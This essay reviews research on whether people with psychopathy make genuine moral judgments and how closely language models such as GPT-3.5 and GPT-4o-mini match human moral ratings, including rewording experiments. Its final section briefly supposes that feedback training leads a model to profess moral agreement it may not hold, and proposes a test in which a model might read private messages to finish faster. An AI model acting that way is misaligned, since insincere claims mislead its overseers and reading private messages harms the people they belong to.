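Psychologists often test moral understanding by asking whether an act would still be wrong if somebody in authority allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013), children as young as three agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but deny that hitting or pulling hair would be. Psychologists call rules like the one against talking conventional and rules like the one against hitting moral.

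In 1995 James Blair gave this test to a small group of psychiatric hospital patients. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, they were legally classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder" and struggled to tell the two kinds of rule apart. Blair thought they had never learned to treat other people's suffering as a special reason against an act, because they did not empathise with victims.

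Blair's patients tended to say, mistakenly, that no rule could be waived, not even the conventional ones. This was unexpected, because someone who doesn't see what is special about hurting people should say that hitting is fine if the teacher allows it. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed so that the hospital would release them sooner. Levy points out that the same answers could mean that the patients thought of all rules as moral.

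In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed the incentive to look good by calling everything seriously wrong. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of wrongful acts and told them that exactly half were wrong whatever the rules said. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, and the researchers concluded that there is too little evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

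Levy objects that the new test measured something different from Blair's, which asked patients for their own opinions. The prisoners had to say what normal people would think, and an anthropologist can do that for a society whose morality she rejects. Telling the prisoners how many acts were in each category also made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the differences in their scores, as one might expect if they were working out how other people use moral words. But higher scores for emotional deficits on the psychopathy measure predicted worse sorting, which is some evidence that feeling matters.

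Neither experiment settles whether these people make moral judgments of their own. In the first they had a reason to lie, and in the second they could succeed by predicting other people's answers.

### How large the deficit is

Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants, leaving out the test of moral and conventional rules. The studies used either dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that would kill five people, or questionnaires about the reasons people give for moral decisions. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so differences in psychopathy accounted for only about 2% of the variation in moral judgment.

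Even this estimate may be too high, because the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Correlations in individual samples ranged from −0.41 to 0.67.

The average is hard to interpret for two further reasons. First, Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for five in the dilemmas as atypical, but a utilitarian with normal feelings would give the same answer. Second, fewer than a tenth of the participants came from forensic or psychiatric settings. The researchers found no significant difference between types of sample, but they had too few samples to detect a modest one.

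In a separate analysis, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether an act harms someone (correlation −0.26). They also gave slightly less weight to fairness (−0.17), purity (−0.15) and authority (−0.14). The larger correlation for harm fits the idea that a lack of empathy affects moral judgment most when someone suffers, but it was not significantly larger than the others.

Other work suggests that the gap depends on the kind of case. In three studies of members of the public, *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits clearly affected judgments about frightening people but barely affected judgments about injuring them. The researchers argue that standard dilemmas miss this because people can solve them by reasoning from abstract principles. Perhaps children hear many explicit rules against hitting and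 far fewer against frightening people, so someone without empathy has fewer rules to rely on when judging whether it is wrong to frighten someone.

### Knowing, judging and choosing

One explanation for the small effects is that people with psychopathy know what is wrong but don't care. Maaike Cima and colleagues proposed this in 2010 after finding that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as other people did.

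*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study in which 102 students said whether a harmful act for the greater good was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to do it but no more likely to call it acceptable. A student with these traits may therefore share other people's moral verdicts but be less bound by them. However, the students only imagined what they would do.

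*Beyond Trolleyology* addresses Levy's objection more directly, with a study of American online workers. Some participants said whether they found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits merely misunderstood society's rules, their traits should have affected both sets of answers equally. If they knew the rules but rejected them, the traits should have affected only the personal answers. The study found that both misunderstanding and rejection play a role. So "they know but don't care" and "they lack moral knowledge" are probably both too simple.

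This evidence is mildly encouraging for Nora, because people with weak moral feelings mostly learn which acts others condemn. But the feelings they do have may have been enough for them to learn this, or somebody with none at all may do much worse.

### How well language models predict human verdicts

Researchers can test a language model for the same knowledge by asking it to rate acts that people have already rated. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues took 464 short scenarios, such as yelling at a waiter or saving someone from an oncoming car, from five earlier papers. After showing 16 examples to GPT-3.5, they had it rate the scenarios from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. In one of the datasets, the correlations stayed above 0.93 for people of different ages and genders.

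This version of GPT-3.5 learned from text, not images. But OpenAI also trained it on human feedback, in which people compared its answers and further training made the kinds they preferred more likely. The result therefore doesn't show what a model can learn about morality from books and web pages alone. Dillion and colleagues cite older models whose ratings of acts as immoral or not correlated with people's at 0.79, so models can probably learn a good deal about morality from text without such feedback.

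Human feedback complicates the moral studies as images complicate the colour studies. But images give a model information that people born blind never get, whereas feedback on its answers gives it more of the correction that Nora already gets from other people when she is wrong.

Dillion and colleagues suggest that moral verdicts may be unusually easy to predict, because so many depend on whether somebody acts intentionally, causes damage and hurts a vulnerable victim. They checked that GPT-3.5 had not memorised the scenarios. However, a model can be well trained on a type of scenario without memorising the exact sentence.

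### Changing a word

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether the agreement holds when the wording stays nearly the same but the meaning changes. They altered a few words in each of 30 of Dillion's scenarios. For example, they changed "shame" to "shave" in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the altered set from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models. The researchers told both people and models that strange words were not errors.

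The table shows each model's correlation with people's average ratings, and how far its ratings moved on average when the wording changed. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points.

| Model | Learned from images | Learned from human feedback | Original wording | Altered wording | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | No | Yes | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | Yes | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
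| Llama-3.1 (70B) | No | Depends on version | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | No | Trained on people's answers in experiments | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

(Meta released Llama-3.1 both with and without training on feedback, and the paper does not specify which was used. CENTAUR is a version of Llama with extra training on about 10 million answers that people gave in 160 psychology experiments.)

Some of the changes hardly affected GPT-4o-mini's ratings. People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and one to release rightfully convicted prisoners at −1.35, while the model rated them at 3.86 and 3.81. People's average rating crossed between ethical and unethical for eight of the 30 scenarios, though sometimes only narrowly, but GPT-4o-mini's did not cross for any.

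The test is a little unfair to the models, because some altered scenarios are bizarre. In one, a man stops his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens, and the right rating is not obvious. People sometimes overlooked the changes too, giving a positive average rating (1.76) to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. Llama's and CENTAUR's ratings still showed some significant agreement with people's after the rewording, and were not reliably more rigid. All four models are old or small by 2026 standards, so newer ones may handle the altered sentences better.

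Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise according to how similar texts look rather than what they mean. That seems too strong even for GPT-4o-mini. Its rating for setting traps rose from −3.96 to −1.59 when the victims changed from stray cats to rats, so its ratings reflected some of the difference, although people's ratings rose much more, from −2.78 to 1.24.

### Other scenarios, moods and cultures

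High correlations can also hide errors in the ratings themselves. In a January 2026 study led by Matthew Grizzard, 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the ratings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts too high and bad acts too low. GPT-4o made these errors even though it had learned from images and human feedback.

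Irrelevant details can also change the models' verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) gave seven models descriptions of acts in which the narrator expressed an unrelated emotion. Positive emotions raised the models' ratings of the acts by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and negative ones lowered them by up to 1.15. In the worst case, this reversed 20% of yes-or-no verdicts. Less capable models shifted more. The models presumably learned from text that cheerful stories tend to contain acceptable acts. One might expect Nora's verdicts not to shift in this way, because she has no feelings for an irrelevant mood to stir.

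A careful experiment that alters a moral dilemma has to show that the new version still poses the same problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) checked this for everyday dilemmas from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers used another model to add trivial details, change the narrator or add remarks meant to shift the blame. Two reviewers read 100 of the altered dilemmas, and both judged that every one kept the original conflict.

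There is less evidence about people outside the West. Dillion and colleagues warned that models cannot predict the judgments of groups missing from their training data, such as the Hadza of Tanzania, and that GPT models lean towards the views of liberal, well-paid and highly educated people. Schröder and colleagues cite later work by Dillion's group in which GPT-4o agreed well with people in various cultures, and a 2024 study by Kwok and colleagues in which models failed to reproduce cultural differences even when told whom to imitate. Both findings could be right, since people in many cultures condemn the same familiar wrongs but disagree about other acts. How well models agree with people outside the West therefore probably depends on which acts researchers ask about.

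### Comparing the errors with those about colour

In the colour studies, text-trained models separated warm from cool colours well but often got the order within each group wrong. The moral ratings show a similar pattern. Schröder and colleagues report the average rating for every scenario, so the correlation can be calculated separately for good and bad acts. With the original wording, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 across all 30 scenarios. The correlation was about 0.56 among the 14 bad acts and about −0.09, or no agreement, among the 16 good acts.

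So most of the 0.99 comes from telling good acts from bad ones. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly every good act between 3 and 4, which left little room to rank them, and 16 acts are too few for a precise estimate. But people rated caring for a sick sister's children (3.40) clearly better than turning down a job with a weapons company (2.40), while the model rated the two almost the same (3.89 and 3.86).

Blind people made a different kind of error. Many of Kim and colleagues' blind participants did not call bananas yellow but still expected two bananas to be the same colour, so they understood the principle without knowing the particular fact. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, gave the familiar verdicts in the rewording experiment, such as that freeing innocent prisoners is good, but didn't adjust them when the reason for the verdict disappeared. The blind adults also did well with the invented objects, which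 are the closest colour equivalent of a scenario with a new meaning.

The model may still have the principle, however, and have misread the sentence or misapplied the principle. If asked outright whether justly convicted criminals should go free, it might well say no. One of GPT-3.5's errors in the 2023 study also looks more like the blind adults' guess that hippos have fur. GPT-3.5 condemned killing enemies in war more harshly than people did, as one would expect if it had applied a general rule against killing and missed an exception.

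People with psychopathy make different errors from language models. They do nearly as well as other people on standard dilemmas but have more trouble judging acts that frighten people. If that finding holds up, their gaps lie where the missing feeling would have helped, much as blind people's gaps lie in facts that sighted people learn by looking. The models' errors with reworded sentences don't correspond to any particular feeling, so they are poor evidence that a lack of moral feeling limits the models.

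Blind participants disagreed with one another more than sighted people did. But GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same rating each time the researchers repeated a question, even where people disagreed widely. Dillion and colleagues therefore say that one model can act as only one participant.

### From predicting a verdict to giving one

A model that predicts people's ratings accurately knows, in at least a thin sense, which verdicts people give. Levy's objection to the prisoner experiment also applies here. To know that an act is wrong, a person has to believe it, and a good anthropologist can predict verdicts she doesn't believe. The instructions asked the models how ethical each act was, but the models also received examples with ratings, so they could do well by continuing the pattern.

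Some people think we should judge moral expertise by the quality of the advice, just as we judge a chess player by the moves, and that little or nothing more is needed. In 2000 Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a "Moral Turing Test", which a machine passes if nobody can tell its moral judgments from a human's. In a stronger version, the machine's judgments must be better than the human's. Schröder and colleagues report that people in a later experiment by Dillion's group rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of an expert ethicist. According to Scientific American, the ethicist was Appiah and there were 900 evaluators. Dillion's group concluded that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

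The dispositional formula for wrongness supports a similar view, because it implies that anyone who can predict how suitable judges would respond can find out what is wrong. Having the feeling oneself would reveal no further fact. But the existing experiments compare models with average ratings from ordinary people, who may be biased or badly informed and so may not be suitable judges. If the formula also requires disapproval to be merited, predicting responses is not enough even in principle.

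Opponents can say that the advice might be excellent and still not be the model's own judgment. Smith made the same point about his blind speaker's reliable colour words. Opponents disagree about what else a judgment requires. Levy requires belief. He expects people with psychopathy to deny that some moral rules bind them if they are asked the right questions and have no reason to make a good impression, which researchers can test. Others require motivation, or the feeling that Nora lacks.

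Levy's kind of question would work badly on a language model. Human feedback rewards answers that people like, so a model will probably say it accepts moral rules whether or not it has anything like a belief. Its behaviour may be more informative. Researchers could ask a model whether reading someone's private messages is wrong, then give it a task it could finish faster by reading them. If it read them, it might still have made the judgment and failed to act on it, as people do. If it refused, and also refused in unfamiliar cases where the same reason applied, that would be better evidence that its verdict is more than a prediction of what people would say.
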